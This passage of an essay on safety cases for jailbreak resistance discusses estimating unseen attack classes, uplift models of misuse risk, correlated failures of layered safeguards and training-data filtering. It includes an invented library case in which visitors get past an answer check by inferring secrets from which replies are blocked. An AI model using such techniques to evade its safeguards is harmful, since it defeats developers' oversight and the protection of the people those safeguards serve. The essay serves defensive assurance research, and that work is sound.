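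More testing of the listed classes can reduce the total doubt only so far. If the developer halves all twenty doubts about those classes, the total falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Even if it eliminates them, the total is still 0.3. Halving only the doubt about whether the list is complete would reduce the total to 0.35, a larger reduction than halving the other twenty doubts together.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that, under this rule, removing part of an argument raises the calculated confidence. If the developer deleted ten of its twenty classes, the total doubt would seem to fall from 0.5 to 0.4. But a shorter list is less likely to be complete, so someone has to increase the 0.3 doubt about completeness. Adding a class improves the case only if it reduces the doubt about completeness by more than the doubt it introduces.

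The sum of doubts must include the chance that the list omits at least one class that would make the claim false. The Good–Turing estimate of 0.025 is only the chance that the next report belongs to an unseen class, so it would be a serious mistake to use it in place of the 0.3 and reduce the total doubt to 0.225. In the library's example, all 200 reports describe successful tricks, and by the Chao1 estimate at least six classes of them are missing from the list. If the library blocks the 14 known classes and claims that no trick works at all, its doubt about completeness should be close to 1, unless its patches also stop tricks that nobody has reported.

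Since 0.3 can't come from Good–Turing, someone has to judge it, and different experts may choose very different numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the absolute values mean little and recommend using them to compare arguments. Large arguments get low confidence under either rule. If every step has three subclaims and a side claim, and confidence at the bottom is 0.99, multiplication reduces it to 0.07 after four levels. Such a low figure doesn't show that an aircraft is unsafe. In the jailbreak example, though, the comparison holds even if experts disagree a lot about the numbers. As long as the doubt about completeness is much larger than the others, the developer will gain more by reducing it.

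### Where an estimate can still help

Estimates of unseen classes are most trustworthy when the testers control the sampling. FAR.AI drew its 1,000 attacks at random from combinations of known techniques, so the draws were close to independent. If researchers sorted the successful combinations into classes, they could sensibly use Good–Turing to estimate how often further random draws would reveal a new class. The estimate would cover only attacks that these techniques can produce, but a developer could use it to decide when further random search was no longer worthwhile. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends this kind of calculation for fuzzing.

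With ordinary reports, a developer can turn the estimate into a forecast and check it. A formula that Böhme takes from ecology predicts that the library's next 200 reports will reveal about three new classes and that the unseen share will then be about 1.1%. This forecast extends to twice the original sample, the limit ecologists usually observe. If ten new classes appear instead, visitors have probably changed their methods or the original sample was a poor guide, and either would be a good reason to reopen the doubt about completeness. If three appear, the librarian has some evidence that the forecasts work for her current visitors, but not for a more skilled attacker who hasn't yet appeared.

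The estimate can also help a developer decide where to look. If most of the classes seen only once involve stories and role-play, testers should probably spend more time there. If the estimated unseen share is still 20% after the developer has removed copies and sorted the attacks sensibly, the developer has a strong reason not to present its list as complete. A low estimate is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because copying and broad classes can both produce one.

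## Arguments that do not depend on a list of attacks

A developer that can't defend its list of attack classes can look for an argument that doesn't depend on a list, like the one CERN's engineers had for broken transmission lines. For a language model, the developer can try three arguments: that it will respond to a jailbreak before attackers can do much harm, that its safeguards will catch a harmful answer whatever prompt produced it, or that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

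Each argument could succeed even if an unknown attack exists, but the developer then has to close other doubts.

| Argument | Doubts that replace "an unknown attack exists" |
|---|---|
| Attackers won't have time to do much harm | The test requests don't represent what attackers would ask; the harm happens faster than the developer responds |
| Safeguards catch harmful answers whatever the prompt | A classifier doesn't recognise the answer as harmful; the layers fail together |
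| The model lacks the knowledge | The filter missed some of it; the model works it out from related material; the attacker supplies it |

### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues wrote an example misuse safety case about novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that somebody following a particular route to large-scale harm would need answered. Testers then try to get the answers by any means they like. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The developer can make this plot without anyone having listed the tester's methods in advance.

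Bans would waste the testers' time, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have lost their accounts and adds a penalty to their hours. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon, while a novice can use only a few answers a day before the next patch. The developer therefore patches during the test after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours.

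Shah and colleagues note that red teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research. Clymer and colleagues attempt it with an "uplift model". Let p₀(t) be the probability that someone who spends time t on an attempt succeeds without any AI assistant. Let p₁(t) be the probability with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p₂(t) the probability with the safeguarded one. Experts also estimate the number of attempts per year, a, the expected damage from each success, D, and the distribution of how long people are willing to keep trying, f(t). The yearly risk without an assistant is then

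R₀ = aD ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

The risk with the safeguarded assistant, R₂, has the same formula with p₂ in place of p₀. The uplift is R₂ − R₀.

The printed formula for R₀ contains p₁ instead of p₀. This is almost certainly a slip, since Clymer and colleagues define p₀ for this case. A developer who copied the formula would never calculate a positive uplift, because safeguards can only lower an attacker's chances compared with p₁, so every assistant with safeguards would seem safe.

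The red team's results determine p₂. If a novice makes Q requests per day and needs extra time E(r) to evade the safeguards for r requests, then

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 requests and makes five a day. With an unguarded assistant, this takes him 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, he finishes on day 60 with the same probability of success. The safeguards reduce the risk because many people would give up before then.

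In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt. Five give up after 20 days and the other five after 60. Evading the safeguards takes the same time for each request, so someone who has to do so has had only about 33 requests fulfilled by day 20.

| | Chance of success by day 20 | Chance of success by day 60 | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 2% | 0.125 |
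| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 20% | 1.25 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.3 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.175 successes per year, or about one every six years. Without safeguards, it would add more than one a year. Whether the lower rate is acceptable depends on how much damage each success does.

E(r) varies between attackers, and replacing it with its average would be a mistake. If half the attackers get past the safeguards immediately and the other half need 80 days, the average is still 40. But by day 60 the first half have the same 20% chance they would have without safeguards, so the overall chance is at least 10% rather than 5%.

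The equation can also overstate how well safeguards work. If evasion takes long enough, p₂ falls below p₀, meaning the attacker would do better without the assistant. The calculated uplift could then be negative, but a real attacker would stop using the assistant. A cautious developer would therefore never let p₂ fall below p₀ in the calculation.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes, although it might also encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. Another is that attempts are independent, which is false when attackers share a jailbreak.

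### What the developer still has to list

This argument depends on a list of routes to harm rather than a list of attacks. The safety case therefore includes another completeness premise, that the assistant can push the risk over the threshold only by helping novices along one identified route. If an expert could use the assistant to do something much worse, or a novice could take a different route, the calculation would omit that harm.

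The developer also has to show that its test requests represent what attackers on that route would ask. Clymer and colleagues concede this is difficult when there are many routes. They suggest testing a harmful task for which the safeguards should be especially easy to beat, such as one very close to legitimate work. If testers fail at that task, they will probably fail at others in the category, though the developer would need evidence for this too.

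These lists are probably easier to defend than a list of jailbreaks, because the steps needed to cause a particular harm depend on facts about the world, and most of those facts don't change when someone invents a new way of prompting. But the example gives little evidence that the lists are adequate. The only evidence it gives that the requests are representative is "Expert assessment", which is also the evidence it gives for most of the uplift model.

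A reviewer can also ask whether the testers are better than the attackers. The hypothetical developer hires people with a record of beating safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, makes sure they own no shares in the company and drops those who do badly. These are good precautions when the attackers are novices. They wouldn't support a claim about a government's hackers, but the safety case doesn't make one.

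The extrapolation worries me less than it might worry a statistician, but only because the developer keeps testing.

Attackers may persist for longer than any tester did, so the developer has to extrapolate the curves beyond the hours it measured. A universal jailbreak would appear as a sudden jump, which the developer could not predict from a smooth trend in the earlier hours.

### Responding before the harm occurs

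In the example, the red team therefore keeps working after release. It looks for new jailbreaks, watches social media and black markets, and updates the risk estimate. If the developer forecasts that the risk will cross the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary.

To find out whether responding within a month could be fast enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers needed time to complete their attempts even with full access to the model. A developer that responded within one month would have acted in time.

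In one part of the safety case, the developer assumes that it has missed an attack and works out what would happen next, without needing to know how the attack works. This seems the most promising part of the case, but the three-month figure comes from example settings rather than data, and a developer with a different model would need its own figure.

A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such harms as an open problem. This is a serious gap for cybersecurity, where an attacker may be able to use a working exploit on the day they get it.

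The month also has to include the time it takes to notice the jailbreak. If attackers keep it secret for ten weeks, the developer has only about three weeks left. A jailbreak that one person keeps to himself adds less risk than the simulation assumes, because nobody else can use it, but one that spreads among attackers without reaching the red team is dangerous.

News of a jailbreak could also attract people who would not otherwise have tried one, but the simulation keeps the rate of attempts the same. A developer could test this doubt by rerunning the simulation with two or ten times as many attempts.

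Finally, the developer has to be willing and able to act. Anthropic dealt with the Fable 5 bypass in 18 days, so a response within a month is feasible for a hosted model. But Anthropic was under orders, and a developer acting voluntarily would have to give up revenue because of a forecast. The developer of an open-weight model can't respond this way because it can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

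Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn against making every estimate as cautious as possible, because repeated false alarms would burden the developer for no benefit. The model is probably more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for producing a number that a regulator should trust.

### Judging answers instead of prompts

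An output classifier checks a language model's answers and blocks the harmful ones. The developer has to define which answers are harmful, but doesn't have to predict which prompts might produce them. The definition of a harmful answer changes less often than the set of prompts that might work. Similarly, a librarian who wants to keep the ending of a mystery novel secret could read each reply before the visitor sees it and block any that names the killer. This would stop quizzes, crosswords and tricks that nobody has invented yet.

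The remaining doubt is that a harmful answer might not look harmful. It could be encoded, or it could be one of several harmless-looking answers that identify the colonel only when combined: that the killer limps, wears medals and once served in India.

Developers respond by adding more layers of protection. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this approach with the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research. Each layer is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

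How much the layers help depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. For two layers with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the probability that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their failures are uncorrelated, both miss 1%. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 5.5%, and if it is 1, the second layer adds nothing.

### Do the layers fail together?

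Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this for checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test set contained 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their mistakes had been independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. A layer of 174 fixed text rules missed 13.4%. When this layer was combined with one of the judges, 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

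This suggests that a developer gains more by combining different kinds of checks than by adding another language model. A check's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it will add to the others. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud services, the layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but it caught no more of the cases that a group of three judges had missed.

However, nobody was trying to fool these checks. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a set from fields they didn't target. A developer therefore can't assume that the rules and judges, which were nearly independent on these test actions, would remain so under an adaptive attack.

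Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did use attackers who adapted. They put seven safeguards around two small open-weight models and asked three questions that people often confuse: whether the same harmful requests succeed when the attacker adapts to each safeguard separately, whether the same prompt gets past two safeguards, and how often an attacker beats the whole system. A developer needs the answer to the third question, which the first two don't provide.

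On one of the models, Vicuna-7B, the strongest layer was a guard model, which is a language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. Without it, attackers got past the other six layers combined on 57% of the requests. A developer who tested the six separately and counted the requests on which all of them failed would have predicted 47%. The best of the six failed on 65% of the requests on its own, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

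No two safeguards had failures that were significantly more correlated than the results of two runs of the same attack on the model without safeguards. Much of the correlation arose because the model answered some harmful requests more readily than others. A raw correlation between two safeguards may therefore reflect differences among the test requests more than the safeguards themselves.

The guard model's results show how an unlisted attack can still undermine this argument. An attack that assembled prompts from stock sentences succeeded on only 3% of requests. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts after reading the replies, succeeded on 19% with about a thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who had tried only the first attack would have greatly overestimated how well the guard model, its best layer, resists attacks. Layers can protect against attacks that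 nobody listed, but any measurement of that protection depends on the attacks in the test.

Extra layers also block harmless requests. The full stack of seven refused 83% of the harmless prompts in one test set, compared with 8% for the model alone. It refused 23 prompts out of 100 that no layer had refused on its own. On a second set, it refused 398 of 400.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only small, old models and single-message attacks, so their percentages don't apply to a frontier system. More generally, they point out that nobody can estimate the correlation between two safeguards if one of them almost never fails in the test. The method is therefore least informative about strong safeguards, which are the ones a safety case would depend on. To test those, the developer has little choice but to attack the assembled system and report the attacks used.

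### Removing the knowledge

The librarian could also give the assistant a copy of the novel without its last chapter. No quiz or crossword can extract a name that the assistant never learned. This single reason rules out a whole class of attacks, but it raises new doubts. A book review in the assistant's training data might name the killer, or the assistant might work out the ending from the clues. A visitor might also paste in the missing chapter.

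In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology. They removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, about 8% of the main training data, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then tested the models on public questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without being very dangerous themselves. When the questions didn't list possible answers to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

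The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models could withstand when their knowledge had only been suppressed after training. This result is relevant even to a hosted model that outsiders can't retrain, because its responses can draw only on information the model has learned, what it can infer, and the prompt itself. If extensive retraining fails to revive the knowledge, that is good evidence that the model doesn't have it, and this evidence applies even to prompts that nobody has tried.

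O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 300 million tokens as a very large amount. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can do that can probably continue longer. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the benchmark and datasets they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead, while trying to preserve knowledge of biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th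 of the computing power. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because frontier models are much larger.

The figure of 7,000 measures how little the model learned, not how much work it takes to restore the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that work more directly in *DETER*. They alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to protein models, using the computing power needed to recover the lost capability.

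### What the filter misses

Filtering depends on labels, and no classifier labels billions of documents perfectly. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks remotely suspicious, but this also removes useful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that one classifier from the biology experiments caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

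Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates such mistakes. They reserve a small part of the model for the unwanted subject and let text labelled as being about that subject change only the reserved part. After training, they set that part to zero. Unlabelled text on the subject can change the whole model, but in practice it mostly changes the reserved part, which already handles the subject.

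In one test, researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. The model learned only as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from about one million. The method slowed general learning by 5 or 6%, but it lets a developer keep a full version of the model for trusted users. The largest model in these experiments had 254 million parameters, and the researchers present their results as a proof of concept.

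Developers can't remove everything by filtering training data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It adds that filtering hasn't produced durable safeguards for some niche scientific topics, and that models are surprisingly good at inferring knowledge from related material in their training data.

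This makes filtering a better fit for some claims than for others. A general-purpose assistant can probably do without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but it is much harder to see how a developer could remove the ability to attack software from a model that people use to find and fix bugs. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right when the same information has both good and bad uses.

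They also suggest that the trend towards better results in larger models could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses or from examples that a search tool finds. They recommend testing models above seven billion parameters and advise developers not to rely on filtering alone.

### Knowledge from outside

An attacker can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions with a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models did well. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to have the same weakness. This doesn't contradict the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but it counts against the claim that the model can't help with the harm.

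O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could probably find it too, so the model adds little. This is convincing for a simple fact, such as a killer's name. It is less convincing for a technical paper that a novice can find but can't understand, because language models are especially good at explaining difficult papers. A developer that relies on removal should therefore test whether novices do better with the filtered model and the relevant papers than with the papers alone.

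Other safeguards can cover part of this gap. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with "circuit breaking", further training that disrupts a model's processing of harmful material. These models resisted using the abstracts. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both, while the developer of a hosted model can prevent this by not letting users retrain it.

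Filtering may also make monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford expect that a model without the filtered knowledge would have to reason at length before it could give a useful answer. Classifiers that read this reasoning would have much more evidence of what the user wanted than a short reply provides.

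## A worked case, before and after a new attack

A developer can't always remove the knowledge it wants to protect. Suppose a library's staff use an assistant to write notes for reading groups, so it has to know how 40 detective novels end, but visitors to the website must not learn the endings from it. The library then has to base its argument on safeguards. This case and its test results are invented.

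The claim is that, in the six months after release, no expert using the public website can find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. An expert is someone who has already jailbroken at least two other assistants, and a jailbreak is universal if it reveals the killer in at least 30 of the 40 novels.

The main safeguard is an answer check, a program with a list of the 40 killers. It blocks any reply that presents the right character as guilty, and the visitor sees a short apology instead. Before release, the library hires five experts to spend 100 hours each looking for a universal jailbreak, and none finds one.

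### Ten doubts

| Name | Doubt | Kind | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | Quizzes, crosswords and similar requests yield a universal jailbreak | Rebutting | The check reads every reply, whatever its format, and 3,000 attempts failed | Closed |
| Languages | Requests in other languages yield one | Rebutting | The check covers 12 languages, and the website blocks replies in any other | Closed |
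| Images | Uploaded pictures yield one | Rebutting | The website accepts only text | Closed |
| Codes | Replies in code yield one | Rebutting | The best of 50 codes worked for 6 of the 40 novels | Accepted |
| Version | The testers examined a version that is no longer in use | Undermining | The version numbers match | Closed |
| Grading | The program that graded the tests missed some successes | Undermining | Staff reread 500 supposed failures and found no killer identified | Closed |
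| Skill | The testers were weaker than the experts in the claim | Undercutting | All five had jailbroken at least two other assistants | Closed |
| Numbers | Five testers are too few | Undercutting | Up to 45% of such experts could still succeed | Accepted |
| Response | Someone publishes a jailbreak, and others look it up before the library blocks it | Rebutting | In two drills, staff blocked a planted technique within three days | Accepted |
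| Unlisted | The list omits a class of attack that matters | Undercutting | Two outside specialists looked for omissions for a week and found none | Open |

"Accepted" marks a residual doubt that the library is willing to tolerate. Six of the ten doubts are closed, so the library records its confidence as 6|10.

The statuses involve some judgement. The website's design rules out image attacks, but 3,000 failed attempts can't prove that no format would work, so a strict reviewer might reopen Formats.

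The bound in the Numbers row is still 45% after 500 hours of testing because the claim is about what an expert can do in 100 hours. The library therefore has only five trials, however many prompts the testers sent. If p is the share of such experts who would succeed, the chance that all five fail is (1 − p)⁵, and setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 0.45. To bring the bound down to 1%, the library would have to hire about 300 experts. Accepting this doubt is a large concession, although it counts the same as Codes.

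In Assurance 2.0, an open doubt leaves the claim unsupported, but Bloomfield and colleagues treat an accepted doubt as false if someone has justified accepting it. Under these rules, the three accepted doubts would not leave the library's claim unsupported, but Unlisted, which is still open, would. The library's managers release the assistant anyway because they don't expect anyone to ever close that doubt.

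### The attack

Two months later, an expert reports a new kind of attack that took her 30 hours to find. She asks the assistant to write alternative endings to a novel, with a different culprit each time. It writes endings in which the vicar and then the doctor did it. When she asks for one in which the colonel did it, she gets the apology, because the colonel is the killer and the answer check has blocked the reply. In a novel with eight suspects, she needs at most seven requests, and the technique works for 38 of the 40 novels.

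The library's claim was therefore false. The answer check had worked as its designers intended, and no reply ever identified the killer.

The library adds a doubt, called Blocking, that visitors can infer the killer from which replies the check blocks. Staff then replace the check with one that has no list of killers. The new check blocks any reply that presents anyone as guilty, so a visitor who asks for alternative endings gets the same apology for every suspect. It also stops people from writing harmless alternative endings. The repair takes nine days, and afterwards the library repeats its tests with five new experts.

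| Doubt | At release | Attack reported | Check replaced | Tests repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formats | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Languages | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Images | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Codes | Accepted | Accepted | Open | Accepted |
| Version | Closed | Closed | Open | Closed |
| Grading | Closed | Open | Open | Closed |
| Skill | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed |
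| Numbers | Accepted | Open | Open | Accepted |
| Response | Accepted | Open | Open | Open |
| Unlisted | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Blocking | Not listed | Confirmed | Closed | Closed |
| Total closed | 6 of 10 | 5 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

The attack reopens three doubts. The doubt about grading reopens because both the program and the staff had looked for replies that identified the killer, so one of the original testers could have stumbled on the trick without anyone noticing. The doubt about numbers reopens because a sixth expert succeeded where five had failed. The doubt about response reopens because the drills had used techniques that staff could stop by adding a rule to the check, whereas this time the check was the problem.

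The repair reopens four more doubts. The earlier results for Formats, Languages and Codes no longer apply, because the old check only had to detect a known culprit and the new one has to recognise any accusation. Version reopens because the library has changed the assistant since the testers examined it. Confidence therefore falls to 3|11 on the day of the repair, although the assistant is probably safer than it was at release.

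After the new tests, confidence is 7|11, slightly above the earlier 6|10, but the same four doubts remain open and Response is in a worse state than before. The score also depends on how the library records repaired faults. Bloomfield and colleagues let an engineer who has repaired a fault mark the doubt as "addressed" and keep it only as a comment. If the library does this with Blocking, its score returns to 6|10.

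Practitioners disagree about whether to keep such doubts in the argument. For *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) interviewed 19 people who prepare assurance cases. Some thought a record of problems and their solutions increases confidence. Others worried that it invites undue criticism from readers who don't know the method.

Nobody could have predicted the attack from the original 6|10. If the library had used the better check from the start, its list and score would have been the same. It could also have raised the score to 7|10 by dealing with the remaining codes, without making the new attack any harder. Only the doubt named Unlisted covered the attack, and the evidence against it was that two specialists had failed to think of anything.

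Better records would at least have made the revision quicker. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each doubt, based on a review of 46 papers. The writer records which version and component the doubt concerns, who raised it, what risk remains and which events should prompt a review. If the library had noted that Formats, Languages and Codes all depended on the answer check, staff could have reopened all three as soon as they replaced it. But the writer can list only events she foresees, and an attack that uses the check's own decisions is harder to foresee than a new version of the check.

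### Stating confidence in advance

The library will keep getting new evidence, some of it unwelcome. Diemert and colleagues designed a pattern for such cases, called incremental assurance. Under each doubt, the writer lists the evidence she has and the evidence she expects to get later. She then writes rules for how much confidence each combination of evidence would justify.

The main example, prompted by experience with a safety case for a Canadian system, comes from air traffic control. Controllers give each aircraft a code, which their software uses to look up everything else about the aircraft. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, a controller might see one aircraft's altitude next to the other. Duplicates are not especially rare, so the engineers claim only that none lasts longer than a tolerable number of seconds.

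One doubt is that an aircraft might arrive from another airspace with a code that is already in use. The engineers answer that the system will detect the duplicate and that people will resolve it in time. Their evidence for detection is software tests, simulations and past field data. But the simulations might not have covered enough operating conditions. The engineers based them on real operations, which by their rule justifies only low confidence on this point. An analysis showing that the simulations cover the known hazardous scenarios would raise that confidence to high, but it isn't available yet. Low confidence here limits confidence in the claims that depend on it, so the engineers can't claim high confidence that the system deals with arriving duplicates.

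The library could write similar rules for the doubt that an expert can find a universal jailbreak of the current version within 100 hours.

| Evidence | Confidence that the doubt is false |
|---|---|
| Known techniques fail | Low |
| Known techniques fail, and so do five testers with 100 hours each | Low |
| Known techniques fail, and so do 30 testers with 100 hours each | Moderate |
| All of this, and good grounds for thinking that the list of attack classes is complete | High |
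| Anyone reports a universal jailbreak | Unknown, until staff repair the fault and repeat the tests |

With 30 testers, the bound on the share of experts who would succeed falls to just under 10%. Calling this moderate is a judgement, and a reviewer may disagree. But the reviewer can see the rule and dispute it before the results arrive, when nobody knows which side it will favour.

The rule about a reported jailbreak is probably the most useful. Diemert and colleagues handle counter-evidence like any other evidence, with a rule for how it changes confidence. If the library writes this rule before release, managers won't have to negotiate what a jailbreak means while people are using it.

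The pattern works less well here than in air traffic control. Evidence about aircraft codes can accumulate for years if the system changes slowly. The library loses most of its evidence each time it replaces its answer check, and has to start again from low confidence. A developer that retrains its safeguards every day would never get beyond low confidence, unless it could show that most changes leave the earlier results valid. Diemert and colleagues also say they are still working out how to combine different degrees of confidence formally.

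### A claim about harm

The air traffic engineers accept that duplicates will happen and promise to deal with them quickly. The library can make the same kind of promise about jailbreaks. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, write that a developer can claim that its system poses no risk at all, but it may have little confidence in that claim. It can instead claim that harm above some level is unlikely, and have more confidence in that.

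The library's new claim is that visitors will get at most 500 endings from the assistant in an average year, because staff will stop any universal jailbreak within five days of its first use. The expected number of endings is

H = λ × r × (d + b)

where λ is the number of universal jailbreaks that come into use each year, r is the number of endings visitors get per day while one works, d is the number of days before staff notice, and b is the number of days they then need to block it. If λ is 2 and r is 50, five days in total gives exactly 500 endings.

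Unlisted no longer defeats the claim, because the library now assumes that two jailbreaks a year will get past its safeguards. The library still has to defend that assumption. If there are four a year, staff have only two and a half days to deal with each.

There are two doubts about the response, whether staff would notice an attack in time and whether they could block it in time. Blocking the alternative-endings attack took nine days, which would miss the deadline even if staff noticed the attack immediately. But the library can stop all discussion of the 40 novels within an hour and then work on the repair without a rush. This annoys visitors, but it reduces b almost to zero.

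The most serious doubt now is that staff won't notice a jailbreak in time. If one goes unnoticed for 30 days, visitors get 1,500 endings from it, three times the yearly limit. The alternative-endings attack could easily have lasted that long, because each time it revealed a killer, the library's logs recorded that the answer check had successfully blocked a reply. Staff learned of the attack only because the expert told them.

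Diemert suggests linking live data to the doubts in an argument, with levels such as "OK", "Warning" and "Danger". The library could count how many blocked replies each visitor receives. This would catch someone using the alternative-endings attack on many novels, but it would miss an attack that doesn't trigger blocked replies. The library could also search the web for people posting the endings. Diemert would call this a lagging indicator, because it changes only after the harm has begun, but it could detect any class of attack as long as the attackers post what they learn.

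This search would miss an attacker who keeps the endings to himself. He would also get fewer endings than a crowd would, which limits the harm if the library counts every ending equally. The smaller number would help much less if a single secret could cause a disaster.

The new claim is easier to defend, but the library still can't be very confident in it. For a seven-part fragment of a cyber misuse case, Barrett and colleagues calculated that they needed 99.3% confidence in every part to be 95% confident in the fragment's claim. The library has nowhere near that much confidence in how quickly its staff would notice an attack they have never seen.

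### The same case in positive form

A positive case for the original claim might have three subclaims: the answer check blocks every reply that identifies the killer, skilled testers have failed to find a universal jailbreak, and staff can block a published technique within three days. A side claim would be that visitors have no other way to learn the killer's identity.

The alternative-endings attack refutes the side claim but not the subclaim about the answer check, since the attack works only because the check blocks the right replies. The writer of the positive case would therefore have missed the attack, as the writer of the eliminative case did, because neither had considered that an attacker could learn something from a blocked reply.

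The eliminative form did draw attention to weaknesses in the evidence. The writer of a positive case could have entered "no universal jailbreak in 500 hours" as evidence without examining it further. To fill in the table of doubts, the library had to ask how that result could be true and still mislead, which led it to the 45%. The table also shows which doubts the library accepted. Diemert and colleagues complain that traditional notations cannot express residual risk, but this is less true now that Goal Structuring Notation has an extension for recording challenges.

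The positive form suits the repair better. The argument is that the new check contains no information about the killers, so nothing it does can reveal one. This covers every trick based on the check's behaviour, including those nobody has tried. Someone writing a positive case might also have asked where the system stores the killers' identities and how they could get out, which leads quite directly to the old check's list.

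The two forms can differ only slightly. Some of Diemert's interviewees found it hard to decide whether to write a concern as a claim or a defeater, since a small change in wording often turns one into the other. Someone writing a positive case who looks for doubts, as Bloomfield and colleagues recommend, could have found everything in the library's table.

### Does the method help reviewers?

Nobody appears to have published a controlled experiment on whether reviewers judge a case more accurately when it is in eliminative form. The best evidence is still the twenty-odd missed problems that Hobbs reports from BlackBerry QNX, and it concerns the people who wrote the case rather than its reviewers.

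An earlier experiment comes closer. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) tested whether the notation people use affects the structure of their arguments. Hobbs later cited it as some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias. If it does, that is a reason to try another notation, but it doesn't show that reviewers who read eliminative arguments make better decisions.

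Diemert's interviews show that practitioners like the method. All 19 had used peer review, and 12 had used defeaters, the second most common technique. One recalled finding "something like 25 problems that we had not seen previously". This is so similar to the QNX account that both may describe the same success. The interviewees came from the investigators' professional networks. They also said they had no clear rule for when to stop looking for doubts. Diemert lists five earlier studies of people who work with assurance cases, all of which used interviews or questionnaires.

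Other research, such as *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), measures the quality of the doubts rather than of the decisions. A reviewer could give every doubt the top score and still approve an unsafe system. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies of their cards to future work. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe a similar gap in safety work generally, where hardly anyone has established whether safety activities are effective and worth their cost.

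A trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could write one safety case in both forms, plant the same flaws in each and assign reviewers to a form at random. They would count the flaws reviewers found, the false alarms they raised and how often they approved a system they should have rejected. Researchers could start with the library's case, leaving in the flaw in the answer check. Both groups should have the same amount of time, because a list of doubts takes longer to read and the extra time alone might lead reviewers to find more flaws.
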